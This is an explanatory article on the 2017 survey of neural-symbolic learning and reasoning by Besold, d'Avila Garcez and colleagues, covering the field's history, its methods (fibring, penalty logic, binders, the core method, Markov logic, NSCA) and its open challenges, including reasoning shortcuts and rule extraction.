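# "Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: A Survey and Interpretation" by Besold, Garcez, Lamb and others

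## What the survey is and how it divides the field

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: A Survey and Interpretation* surveys work that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. A neural network consists of simple numerical units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Symbolic logic represents knowledge as explicit sentences and uses fixed rules to derive conclusions from them. A system that combines the two is called "neural-symbolic", though later authors mostly write "neuro-symbolic". The survey has fourteen authors, including Tarek Besold, who is listed first, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Pascal Hitzler, Pedro Domingos and Luís Lamb. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in November 2017, and it later became, almost unchanged, the first chapter of a book on neuro-symbolic AI.

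Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) call their paper an "opinionated survey", and several of them had built systems that they describe in it. Its general part is best read as one group of researchers' view of their field.

### Why researchers wanted to join the two

*Neurons and Symbols* (d'Avila Garcez, 2010) compares the strengths and weaknesses of logic-based systems and neural networks. Logic-based systems reason well and make it fairly easy to see why a conclusion follows, but they learn poorly and are brittle when the data are noisy. Neural networks learn well from noisy data, but as of 2010 their reasoning was limited (d'Avila Garcez lists the lack of recursion and of any way to match variables), they gave little explanation of their output, and it was hard to teach them new things bit by bit.

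Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (2005), stress a more practical problem. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, where nobody can inspect, correct or reuse it. Their example is TD-Gammon, a program that reached the level of professional backgammon players by playing against itself. Its strategies would be useful in symbolic form, but the network doesn't represent them that way. An expert may also know part of the answer before training starts and have no good way to give it to the network.

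Another motive was scientific. Human thought runs on neurons, yet people manipulate symbols and follow abstract arguments, and nobody could explain in detail how neurons produce this kind of thought. Besold and colleagues think that explaining this requires both logic and connectionism, the study of mind and computation through networks of simple connected units.

They also had theoretical grounds for thinking the combination possible. According to the results they cite, networks and symbolic systems can in practice compute the same things, and each can stand in for the other with polynomial overhead, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Besold and colleagues caution that almost all of these results prove that a counterpart exists without giving a method for building it. Most neural-symbolic research has tried to supply such methods.

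### From a workshop series to a book chapter

The community behind the survey was small and met regularly. Hitzler started its annual workshop, NeSy, according to Reichart (2022) in *Hitzler publishes of book on neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence*, a Kansas State University announcement. The first workshop was held in Edinburgh in 2005, alongside a large international AI conference, and each one lasted a day. For the tenth anniversary, d'Avila Garcez, Marco Gori, Hitzler and Lamb organised a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, from 14 to 19 September 2014. In the announcement, Dagstuhl's *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2014), the organisers promised a "neural-symbolic manifesto" and a shared framework for evaluating systems, and admitted that the lack of systematic evaluation was one of the field's most serious drawbacks. Specialists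 in machine learning, knowledge representation, computer vision, language processing and cognitive science attended, according to the official report by d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2015), *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (Dagstuhl Seminar 14381)*. Seven of the participants later co-wrote the survey.

A short paper on "contributions and challenges", *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues, 2015), came out of the seminar and shares five of its ten authors with the survey. It reports that networks could by then represent a good deal of propositional logic, whose smallest parts are whole statements, and of related logics. The hardest part of the programme was first-order logic, which adds variables, relations and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Systems for it had worked only in small examples, and attempts to make them useful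 in practice had so far failed.

Besold submitted the much longer survey to arXiv on 10 November 2017, with the comment "58 pages, work in progress". Hitzler and Sarker (2021) made it the first of seventeen chapters in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (IOS Press), on pages 1 to 51. The computer science bibliography dblp dates that volume to 2021, but a library catalogue lists it as Hitzler (2022). In an opening note to the chapter, Besold and colleagues explain that they left the text "mostly untouched", apart from minor corrections and updated references to works first cited as preprints, and that it gives a historical, pre-2017 perspective.

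Daniel Lowd is one of the fourteen authors listed on arXiv but is not among the thirteen listed at the head of the chapter. The website of Hitzler's laboratory lists *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* as a book chapter but still includes Lowd as an author.

Most of the authors were computer scientists. D'Avila Garcez, Hitzler, Lamb, Sebastian Bader and Gerson Zaverucha had worked on putting logic into neural networks. Gadi Pinkas had done so since 1991 with symmetric networks, in which every connection works equally in both directions. Domingos, Lowd and Hoifung Poon had studied probabilistic logic, where a formula holds to some degree of strength. Howard Bowman had published on human attention and working memory. Kai-Uwe Kühnberger had worked on analogy and on how networks learn logical theories. The chapter lists Besold at a philosophy and ethics group in Eindhoven and Leo de Penning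 at a company. The remaining author is Priscila Machado Vieira Lima.

Lamb, of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, is eighth of the fourteen authors. The names after Besold and d'Avila Garcez are in alphabetical order, so Lamb's position doesn't show how much Lamb contributed, and the survey does not state who wrote which part. Its references do include Lamb's earlier work. A 2007 paper by Lamb, Borges and d'Avila Garcez gives a way to run temporal logic, the logic of "before", "since" and "sometime in the future", on a neural network. The survey takes its general picture of a neural-symbolic system from a 2009 book by d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay. Lamb also co-wrote the papers on NSCA, the driving-assessment agent that is the survey's main applied example.

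The 2017 survey's overview, aims, cycle and account of fibring, all described below, repeat d'Avila Garcez's 2010 paper almost word for word. That paper is subtitled "A Manifesto", and the survey also presents its general section partly as a manifesto of its authors' views. Small changes soften the 2010 claims, apparently because a larger group had to agree on a text that began as one person's programme. D'Avila Garcez wrote that representation "precedes learning", which became "initially precedes learning" in the survey. He also treated modularity, the building of a system from separate networks with separate jobs, as a key feature of neural-symbolic systems. The survey describes it as a feature of "many" of them and adds that one can also start from an unstructured network and let training shape it.

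### Three aims and a cycle

Besold and colleagues say that translation between logic and networks has one of three aims: to implement a logic in a neural network, to describe a network in logic, or to build a hybrid system that learns from data and also contains rules. D'Avila Garcez and Gabbay had already given a version of this list in *Fibring Neural Networks* (2004).

Three sentences illustrate the first aim: it is raining; if it is raining, the road is wet; if it is raining and the road is wet, the road is slippery. In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke found a method for turning such sentences into a network, which Bader and Hitzler explain. Every statement gets one input unit and one output unit. Every rule gets a middle unit that switches on only when all the rule's conditions are on. If all weights are 1, a threshold of 1.5 works for the slippery-road rule, because one active condition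 adds up to 1 and two add up to 2. The fact "it is raining" has no conditions, so its middle unit is always on. Each output unit feeds back into the matching input unit.

If every statement is off at the start, the first pass turns on "raining", the second adds "wet", and the third adds "slippery". After that, nothing changes. The network has settled on the set of statements that the rules make true, which logicians call a model of the rules. A network without the middle layer cannot represent some sets of rules, and even with it, the network settles this way only for sets that meet certain restrictions on their form.

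The second aim is the reverse, to produce a description of a given network. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes "and" if its threshold is 1.5 and "or" if its threshold is 0.5. McCulloch and Pitts built on this correspondence between units and logical operations in 1943. It extends to whole networks, because *n* on-off units have only 2^*n* possible joint states. A list of which state follows which under each input is a finite automaton, a standard symbolic object. This description is exact, but it soon grows too long to read, since ten units already give 1,024 states.

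A hybrid learner also needs units that respond smoothly instead of jumping from off to on, so that backpropagation can train the network. Backpropagation traces the error at the output back through the connections and corrects each weight a little. CILP, one of the survey's example systems, works this way. A network that began with the rules about rain could train on records of dry roads that were slippery in frost, and its weights would shift to fit them.

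Besold and colleagues then describe the life of such a system as a cycle of four steps:

1. Translate existing rules into the network.
2. Let the network learn more from examples.
3. Run the network, which counts as reasoning.
4. Extract symbolic rules from it.

In the road example, the last step should yield a new rule, "if there is frost, the road is slippery", which an engineer could check and put back in at step 1. According to the survey, extraction should provide explanations and make it easier to maintain a system or transfer its knowledge to another task.

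Before the training in step 3, running the network provably draws the consequences of its rules. Training changes the weights, and nobody then knows exactly which rules the network follows, so the claim that it is reasoning depends on how well step 4 extracts them. In 2005 Bader and Hitzler judged that no extraction method was yet fully satisfactory in accuracy, efficiency, soundness and readability together. They also observed that most studies dealt with only part of the cycle, and named CILP as one of the few systems to cover representation, learning and extraction.

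The survey also divides the field into principles, mechanisms and applications. Principles are ideas from symbolic computation that a network can use, such as recursion or a particular logic. Mechanisms are the algorithms that implement those ideas, from the spreading of activation to the training method. Besold and colleagues stress mechanisms because they see neural-symbolic networks as "efficient computational models, not representational tools". The applications they list include bioinformatics, fault diagnosis, fraud prevention and training simulators.

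### Fibring and the layered picture

The survey's running example in this general part is fibring, Gabbay's method for combining different logics, which he and d'Avila Garcez extended to neural networks in 2004. In their version, a unit in one network can itself be a whole network, and a fibring function specifies how activity in the outer network changes the weights of the inner one. In the survey's terms, recursion is the principle and the fibring function is the mechanism. As a possible application, Gabbay and d'Avila Garcez describe a robot whose vision and planning networks are trained separately but work together through such a function.

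The logical motive for combining networks is to represent nested rules. A simple network can represent "if *a* then *b*", but "if (if *a* then *b*) then *c*" has one rule inside another. Network B could encode the inner rule. Network A would then have a single unit that stands for all of B, and would encode the step from that unit to *c*.

A numerical example shows what fibring adds to a network's power. Network B is a chain of three units with both weights at 1, so it outputs whatever number it receives. B sits inside the input unit of network A, a chain of the same kind, and the fibring function multiplies B's weights by A's input. If A's input is 3 and B's own input is held at 1, both of B's weights become 3, the signal grows from 1 to 3 to 9, and A outputs 9. Together, the two networks square any number exactly. An ordinary feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input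 to output, can approximate squaring to any desired accuracy, but only over a bounded range of inputs.

D'Avila Garcez and Gabbay also show that fibred networks can compute any polynomial by embedding one network for each power of *x*, and the survey cites this result as evidence that fibred networks are more expressive than standard ones. The result is correct, but the gain comes from the fibring function. Ordinary units add weighted inputs, and here the designer has supplied multiplication. The weights also have to be reset between inputs. After an input of 3, the weights of B stay at 3, so the next input has to be 1/3 to return them to 1. The example in the 2004 paper alternates between numbers and resets in this way. An input of 0 would leave the weights at 0 permanently.

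Besold and colleagues also use fibring to describe how a system could handle relations. Suppose one network represents P(X,Y), "doctor X works at clinic Y", and another represents Q(Z), "Z is a working day". A third network, one level up, can learn to map these two concepts onto a new relation R(X,Y,Z), "X sees patients at Y on Z", so that P(X,Y) ∧ Q(Z) → R(X,Y,Z) holds.

Repeating this over several levels gives the architecture in the survey's first figure, a stack of horizontal planes that each hold a group of networks and are connected vertically by fibring. A single unit expands into its own network on the level below, which gives a more specialised account of what the unit stands for. Several networks combine on the level above into one that represents relations between them. Change over time, alternative outcomes and the knowledge of different agents are all represented within a plane.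 The lowest level takes in raw data and each higher level produces a more abstract version, much as in a deep network. The same simple structure recurs at every level so that one algorithm can be used throughout.

In d'Avila Garcez's 2010 paper, this layout had the caption "Fibred network ensembles". The survey presents it as a general overview of a neural-symbolic system, a much broader claim that the survey's own cases do not support. NSCA, for instance, runs on a single two-layer network with feedback over time. The figure is better understood as a design that some of the authors hoped to achieve.

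Fibring remained mostly theory. D'Avila Garcez and Gabbay left open which logics fibred networks could represent and which fibring functions to use, and the survey still lists putting fibring into practice and learning the fibring function as open research issues. Two of the survey's authors, d'Avila Garcez and Besold, have since returned to the question of which logics fibred networks can represent, with three co-authors. Their paper, *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2025), studies how the fibring of networks corresponds to the fibring of modal logics (logics of necessity, knowledge or time).

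### A looser scheme than the one from 2005

Two of the survey's fourteen authors, Bader and Hitzler, had already published a much finer classification. Earlier schemes had tried to give every system one place in a tree, but Bader and Hitzler argued that many design choices are independent of each other. They replaced the tree with eight distinctions on three axes: how the network and the symbols relate, which language the symbols belong to, and what the system is for.

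| Axis | Distinction | What separates the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Interrelation | Integrated or hybrid | One network does the symbolic work, or separate problem-solvers run side by side |
| Interrelation | Neuronal or connectionist | Units close to biological neurons, or general artificial ones |
| Interrelation | Local or distributed | A definite unit or group of units for each piece of knowledge, or knowledge spread over the network |
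| Interrelation | Standard or nonstandard | Simple uniform units that the usual training methods can handle, or a special design |
| Language | Symbolic or logical | Structures such as automata and grammars, or formulas of a logic |
| Language | Propositional or first-order | Whole statements only, or variables and relations as well |
| Usage | Extraction or representation | Getting knowledge out of a network, or putting it in |
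| Usage | Learning or reasoning | Improving from examples, or drawing conclusions |

SHRUTI, which Shastri and Ajjanagadde published in 1993, shows how the scheme works. It keeps track of variables by when its units fire. It is integrated and biologically inspired, stores knowledge locally and has a nonstandard design. Its language is a small fragment of first-order logic, and it represents knowledge and reasons with it but learns very little. Bader and Hitzler point out that nonstandard designs make structured knowledge easier to represent but often give up powerful training methods.

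The two surveys use the word "hybrid" differently. Bader and Hitzler use it for systems with separate components working in parallel, which they leave out of their survey. Besold and colleagues use "tightly-coupled hybrid system" for a single network that can be interpreted logically, which would count as integrated in Bader and Hitzler's 2005 scheme.

The 2017 survey cites the 2005 one as an overview of results but does not sort its material by the eight distinctions. It offers a loose framework and a set of cases, not a classification of every system. The three aims overlap, since CILP is both a neural implementation of a logic and a hybrid learner. The four steps are stages of work on a single system, and the three headings also all apply to the same system, as the survey shows by discussing NSCA under each. Besold and colleagues give a section to Markov logic networks, which attach weights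 to first-order formulas, as a closely related success, although these contain no neural network in the usual sense. The 2005 scheme and Henry Kautz's later taxonomy are more helpful for finding the class to which a given system belongs.

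## How the survey's example systems put logic into networks

### NSCA: rules about time

The Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent (NSCA) takes data from a driving simulator and predicts the marks an instructor would give the driver. Its designers can load it with rules in temporal logic before training, and it can also learn rules from the data.

The network is a kind of Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Visible units hold the current facts, such as "it is raining" or a speed of 31.5, and each hidden unit stands for one rule. The hidden layer also receives its own state from the previous time step, so a rule can refer directly to what held one step ago but no further back.

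Many driving rules reach back further than that. In one of the survey's examples, a car counts as approaching an intersection if it has been moving towards it since it came within some distance *x*. This has the form "A since B", and the 2007 method of Lamb, Borges and d'Avila Garcez splits it into two rules that need only one step of memory:

- If B holds now, then "A since B" holds now.
- If A holds now and "A since B" held one step ago, then "A since B" holds now.

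A and B are visible units, "A since B" is a hidden unit, and a connection from the hidden unit back to itself carries its value forward. Suppose the car comes within distance *x* at step 1 and keeps moving until it stops at step 4. The hidden unit turns on at step 1 because of B, stays on at steps 2 and 3 because of A and its own earlier state, and turns off at step 4. In NSCA, all of this holds only with some probability, and training can adjust *x* to fit how people drive.

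To predict a mark, the network uses the visible units to calculate how probable each rule is, then uses the rules to calculate the expected values, including any missing marks. De Penning, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2014), in *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agents*, call the first step deduction and the second abduction. Training uses the differences between expected and observed values. To extract a rule, the designers switch on a single hidden unit and record which visible values go with it. A positive weight gives a condition of the form "at least this much", and a negative weight gives "at most this much".

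De Penning, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent for Online Learning and Reasoning*, ran a small driving test in which five students drove five scenarios each. They recorded 43 measurements every 30 milliseconds, and three instructors marked five skills, such as vehicle control and safe driving, from 0 to 100. Besold and colleagues describe instructors who were present during the drives and an agent that observed their marks in real time. But according to the 2011 paper, the instructors gave their marks afterwards, and the agent then received them together with the recordings.

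Besold and colleagues report that NSCA's marks were similar to the instructors'. The evidence in the 2011 paper is two plots of marks over time and two extracted rules, with no overall error figure or comparison with another method. One of the rules, with a confidence of 0.72, connects a traffic-flow mark above about 50 with second gear or higher, which the designers find plausible. But the same rule has a dozen conditions on the simulator data, including map coordinates of a cyclist and another car, and refers to the previous state of 13 other rules. An instructor could hardly check it, and the coordinates tie it to one spot on the simulator's map.

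De Penning and colleagues called the experiment small, and the survey repeats their caveat that driving experts still had to evaluate the model with many scenarios and a large group of trainees. The survey also cites later uses of NSCA to recognise actions in video and driving styles from sensors in real cars. It reports that NSCA outperformed the state of the art in recognising driving styles.

### Logic as energy

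NSCA's designers adapted their translation between rules and weights from Gadi Pinkas's work on symmetric networks. Such a network tends to move towards states with lower energy, a number that depends on which units are on. *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) introduced penalty logic, which gives each formula a penalty for breaking it. Pinkas showed that any set of these formulas can be translated into a symmetric network, and any symmetric network into a set of these formulas. The energy of a state equals the total penalty of the formulas it breaks, up to a constant.

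The survey illustrates this with two conditions, "not X or not Y or Z" and "X or Y". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first condition fails only if X and Y are 1 and Z is 0, and XY(1 − Z) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. The second fails only if X and Y are both 0, which (1 − X)(1 − Y) picks out in the same way. With penalties of 1 and 2, the energy is

E = XY(1 − Z) + 2(1 − X)(1 − Y) = 2 − 2X − 2Y + 3XY − XYZ.

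Besold and colleagues give the energy as XYZ − 3XY + 2X + 2Y in both the 2017 version and the book chapter. That polynomial equals 2 − E, so its sign is wrong.

| State | Broken condition | Correct energy E | Printed polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0, Z either | "X or Y" | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly one of X and Y is 1, Z either | None | 0 | 2 |
| X = 1, Y = 1, Z = 0 | "not X or not Y or Z" | 1 | 1 |
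| X = 1, Y = 1, Z = 1 | None | 0 | 2 |

A network that lowered the printed polynomial would move away from every solution and could settle only in a state that breaks one of the conditions. The sign error probably comes from a change of convention. *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization* (Pinkas and Dechter, 1995) uses "goodness", which is energy with the sign reversed, so the network should maximise it. Apart from a constant, the survey's polynomial is a correct goodness function. The method itself is sound. With the right sign, this small network can always reach a solution by changing one unit at a time, because every wrong state has a neighbour with lower energy.

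The term XYZ involves three units at once, while an ordinary connection joins two. Pinkas showed in *Symmetric Neural Nets and Propositional Logic* that extra hidden units can remove such terms. Here one hidden unit, H, is enough, and 2H − HX − HY − HZ replaces −XYZ. With H set to make the new expression as low as possible, its value is −1 if X, Y and Z are all on and 0 otherwise, the same as −XYZ. Larger problems can require many extra units, and *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021) criticises Pinkas's networks as complicated to build and inefficient to train.

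Penalties also let a network handle conflicting rules. Suppose "birds fly" has a penalty of 1 and "penguins do not fly" has a penalty of 5. If the input is a penguin, which is also a bird, ordinary logic would derive a contradiction. In the network, the state with the lowest energy violates only the rule with the smaller penalty, so the penguin doesn't fly.

### Binders and proofs

X, Y and Z above each stand for a whole statement, but rules about people and their relations need variables. The survey here takes up a challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that any model of thought must build complex representations out of simpler ones. The meaning of the whole must depend on the parts, and operations must follow that structure. "John" means the same in "John loves Jane" and "Jane loves John", but a network with one group of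 units for the lover and another for the loved has to learn about John twice, once in each role. *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory* (Blutner, 2009) summarises Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion: the proper role of networks in cognitive science is merely to implement symbolic theories.

The technical side of the challenge is variable binding, which means keeping track of which value fills which role. Besold and colleagues judge that earlier solutions could express too little, took up too much space or relied on central control. They favour a method by Pinkas, Lima and Cohen that uses general-purpose binders. A binder is a group of units that works as a pointer, and two items are bound if the same binder points to both. Binders can also point to other binders. For example, one binder can join "mother" to "Anne", and another can join "mother" to the first binder, which gives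 Anne's mother's mother. Binders aren't tied to particular rules, so the network can use any free one, and if one fails, another can replace it.

The survey's example has two rules. Everyone's mother is their parent, and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The query asks for a grandparent of Anne, and the network should settle into a state that represents this proof:

1. Anne's mother is a parent of Anne (from the rule about mothers).
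2. If Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother, and Anne's mother is a parent of Anne, then Anne's mother's mother is a grandparent of Anne (from the rule about grandparents).
3. If Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother, then she is a grandparent of Anne (from 1 and 2).
4. Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother (the rule about mothers again).
5. Anne's mother's mother is a grandparent of Anne (from 3 and 4).

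The proof uses the rule about mothers twice with different people, so that rule needs more than one set of units to hold its values. The network's weights encode what counts as a valid proof, for instance that each line must be a stored rule, a copy of another line or the result of combining two others. A state with the lowest possible energy meets all these constraints at once, so the network doesn't derive the lines in order. *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) had already worked this out in detail for propositional logic and sketched the first-order version. The designer must set a maximum proof length, because without one the problem is undecidable.

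Besold and colleagues give the size of the working memory, the part of the network that holds the proof, as O(*n* log *k*), where *n* is the length of the proof and *k* is the size of the knowledge base. Going from a thousand rules to a million would therefore only double the working memory for a proof of the same length. In the 1991 design, the size of the whole network grew with the cube of the maximum proof length and in direct proportion to the number of rules. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the newer one leaves out the connections that store the rules.

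A network may still fail to find a proof that exists. Pinkas and Dechter give an algorithm that always finds the lowest energy if the connections form a tree. They prove that if the connections contain cycles, no algorithm can guarantee this when the units are deterministic and all follow the same procedure. Their counterexample is a ring of six units whose lowest-energy states are 010101 and 101010. If the units all start alike and update in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, each unit always receives the same inputs as the one opposite and ends up with the same value. Opposite units differ in both lowest-energy states, so the ring never reaches either.

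The survey counts Boltzmann machines among the mechanisms that this result affects, but the theorem covers only deterministic units. Boltzmann machines can instead get stuck in a local minimum, a state where every small change raises the energy even though a lower-energy state exists. They eventually reach the lowest energy if their randomness decreases slowly enough, but Pinkas and Dechter note that a suitable schedule is hard to find in practice. Besold and colleagues accept that their proof networks, which have many cycles, are incomplete for this reason. They mention a compiler that produces networks with thousands of units, but don't report how often these networks find a proof or how long they take.

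### The core method: a whole model in one number

The core method is meant to represent everything that a set of rules makes true, whereas a proof network holds only the facts that one proof needs. It extends the network for wet and slippery roads described earlier, where each pass adds the statements that follow in one step from those already there. Logicians call the set of rules a program and this one-step operation its immediate consequence operator. When the rules contain variables, there can be infinitely many statements, so a network can't have a unit for each.

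Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr found a way around this in 1999. They numbered the possible basic facts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and called a fact's number its level. They coded a set of true facts as a single real number, the sum of *b*^(−level) over all facts in the set, where *b* is greater than 2. Written in base *b*, the code has a 1 at the position given by each true fact's level and a 0 everywhere else.

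With *b* = 2, the code would be ambiguous. The set containing only fact 1 has the code 1/2, but so does the set of all the other facts, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. With *b* = 4, the codes of these two sets are 1/4 and 1/12. For any *b* above 2, the terms for all later facts add up to less than the term for the fact before them, so different sets always get different codes.

Take a program with two rules: *p* holds of 0, and if *p* holds of a number, it holds of the next one. Let "*p* holds of 0" have level 1, "*p* holds of 1" level 2, and so on. One application of the rules moves every true fact up a level, which divides the code by 4, and adds the fact at level 1, which contributes 1/4. On codes, the operator is therefore

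f(x) = x/4 + 1/4.

The codes start at 0 for the empty set, then go to 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328125 and so on, approaching 1/3. This limit is the code of the program's full model, where *p* holds of every number, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. A single unit with weight 1/4, a constant input of 1/4 and feedback to itself could compute these codes.

Most programs give a more complicated function, which a network can only approximate. If the operator is continuous, an ordinary feedforward network can approximate the function to any desired accuracy, but higher accuracy requires more hidden units. Bader, Hitzler and others also designed small networks with non-standard units that come closer to the right answer the longer they run.

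For repeated application to lead to the model, the operator must also be contractive, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together by at least some fixed factor. The function above is contractive because it divides every distance by 4. The rule "*p* holds of 0 if *p* does not hold of 0" gives an operator that fails this condition. It sends the empty set to the set containing only the fact that *p* holds of 0, and sends that set back to the empty set, so the codes alternate between 0 and 0.25 forever.

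Precision is another limit, because a standard 64-bit number has room for fewer than 30 facts at *b* = 4. The learning experiments that Besold and colleagues describe used vectors of several numbers instead. Bader and others trained a randomly initialised network on pairs, each containing a set of facts and its immediate consequences. When they fed the output back in as input, the network converged to the program's model. This shows that a network can learn the operator, but the researchers generated the training pairs from a known program. Learning unknown rules from noisy observations is much harder, and Besold and colleagues mention that some researchers had turned to more practical methods that first convert first-order data into propositional form.

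### Markov logic: weighted formulas without a neural network

Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos presented Markov logic in 2006. Its weighted first-order formulas together give a probability for every possible state of affairs. The user supplies a list of individuals, and the system fills in the variables in every possible way to get the formulas' ground instances. The probability of a state *x* is

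P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ w_i n_i(x)),

where w_i is the weight of formula *i*, n_i(x) is the number of its ground instances that are true in *x*, and *Z* is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

In the survey's example, "smoking causes cancer" has weight 1.5 and "friends share smoking habits" has weight 1.1. All else equal, each broken instance of the first formula multiplies a state's probability by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, and each broken instance of the second multiplies it by e^(−1.1), or about 0.33. Given that Anna smokes, the state without cancer is 0.22 times as probable as the state with it, so her chance of cancer is 1/1.22, or about 82%. If she doesn't smoke, it is 50%, because neither formula then affects her chance of cancer. In ordinary logic, a single smoker without cancer would contradict the first formula.

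Inference is difficult because the number of formula instances grows quickly with the number of individuals. Among 1,000 people there are a million possible friendships, counting each direction separately, and the formula "friends of friends are friends" has a billion instances. Lifted inference reduces the work by treating individuals as a group when the evidence doesn't distinguish them, so it helps less when much is known about each person. Learning the weights also takes a lot of computation, because each adjustment requires inference over the current model.

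Sum-product networks, which Poon and Domingos introduced in 2011, avoid the problem by restricting the model's structure. They compute probabilities by passing values up through a graph of weighted sums and products, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Besold and colleagues report that a version for relational data, which Domingos also co-developed, was much faster and more accurate than Markov logic on social networks and automated debugging.

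Markov logic doesn't use a neural network, but it is mathematically very close to Pinkas's networks. Adding the weights of the true instances ranks states in the same order as subtracting the weights of the broken ones, and the total weight of the broken ones is Pinkas's energy, E. A Boltzmann machine at temperature 1 (temperature sets how random its units are) visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−E), which is also the Markov logic formula. With the penalties of 1 and 2 from the X, Y and Z example, both assign a total probability of about 89% to the five solutions. The survey itself compares Markov logic to a high-order Boltzmann distribution.

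All four systems turn formulas into numbers and use a numerical process for deduction. Three of them allow a formula to be broken for a penalty, so they tolerate noise and exceptions. The core method has no such penalties, and its errors come only from how well the network approximates the operator. Markov logic was the most widely used of the four, but its wide use is evidence for putting weights on formulas and little evidence about whether neural networks can reason.

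## The challenges the survey set and where they stand

Besold and colleagues thought that most work up to 2017 had used ideas from one side to improve either learning or reasoning, and had rarely advanced both together. They name three main challenges: to find the limits of what networks can represent, to find representations that suit both learning and reasoning, and to extract knowledge effectively from very large networks. Under these they list eleven research issues, each of which they think could support a research programme of its own:

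1. Reconcile learning in first-order logic with reasoning in it.
2. Adopt semi-supervised learning (from partly labelled data) and incremental learning.
3. Measure what massive parallelism gains at large scale.
4. Build agents that learn, reason and act in a cycle.
5. Find representations from which a system can learn how its networks should fit together.
6. Extract rules from networks with "thousands of neurones" and make them interpretable.
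7. Use fibring in practice and learn the fibring function.
8. Explain why connectionist and symbolic methods behave differently in applications.
9. Develop a proof theory and a type theory for neural networks.
10. Develop methods for analogy and abduction (inference to an explanation), with the aim of automating the scientific method.
11. Model attention, and model and contrast emotions and utility functions.

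The survey gives no test of success for any of these challenges, so deciding whether later work has settled one is partly a matter of judgement. In the 2015 paper from the Dagstuhl seminar, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues did propose judging applications by accuracy, efficiency and the readability of the knowledge they produce.

### First-order logic: right answers from wrong concepts

Reasoning needs definite symbols, but backpropagation only works with quantities that change smoothly. The core method could represent first-order rules but learned them only in small demonstrations. Markov logic could learn weights for such rules but had no neural network to process raw inputs such as images.

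Many later systems use a neural network to turn the input into probabilities for a set of named concepts, and a layer of logic to derive the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains the main designs using the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose that, for one dashcam image, the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to each action. The car may go only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. This result changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so backpropagation can carry an error in the final answer back through the logic. Logic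 Tensor Networks work in a similar way but use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities.

The training data usually contain only images and correct actions, because labels for every pedestrian and every light are expensive. This causes a failure called a reasoning shortcut. If the network swaps the two concepts, so that the pedestrian gets 0.9 and the red light 0.2, the probability of "stop" is still 0.92, so training on the actions doesn't favor the correct version over the swapped one. If engineers then reused the swapped network with a new rule that the car may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, the car would drive into pedestrians because the network reports them as red lights.

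The same thing happens in arithmetic. A system that learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, can read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get 9.

According to Marconato and colleagues, changing the architecture isn't enough to prevent shortcuts, which depend on the rules, the training data, the range of functions the network can learn and the training objective. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) propose labelling a handful of examples as prototypes and training the system to take account of how similar each input is to them. They report that this effectively avoids shortcuts even with very little data. But Marconato and colleagues still consider finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling an open problem.

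Learning and reasoning now work together in one trainable system, which is real progress, but first-order learning would also include finding the rules. In these systems, people normally write the rules, and the network learns only the concepts that appear in them. Exact reasoning can also take a lot of computation, because twenty yes-or-no concepts already have more than a million combinations, although DeepProbLog can often compress the calculation.

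### Rule extraction from large networks

Extracting knowledge from a trained network was hard in 2017 because the network spreads what it has learned over many units. But Besold and colleagues were encouraged by one result from 2015, when Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei found single cells in a recurrent text network with a recognisable function, such as counting the length of a line or tracking the indentation of program code.

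Work of this kind has since grown into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects it to research from the 1990s that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. The field usually produces features and circuits rather than rules. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable in the input, and circuits are parts of a network that together produce some behaviour.

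Some recent studies do produce rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These heads bring in information from earlier words. The researchers split each head's output into features and looked for pairs of words or input features that switch a feature on. One feature, for example, responds to "then" if "If" came earlier. Other rules suppress an output. A Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English", while Montreal followed by "speaks" would suppress it. Around 100 simple promoting rules describe most features well, though less well in the higher layers.

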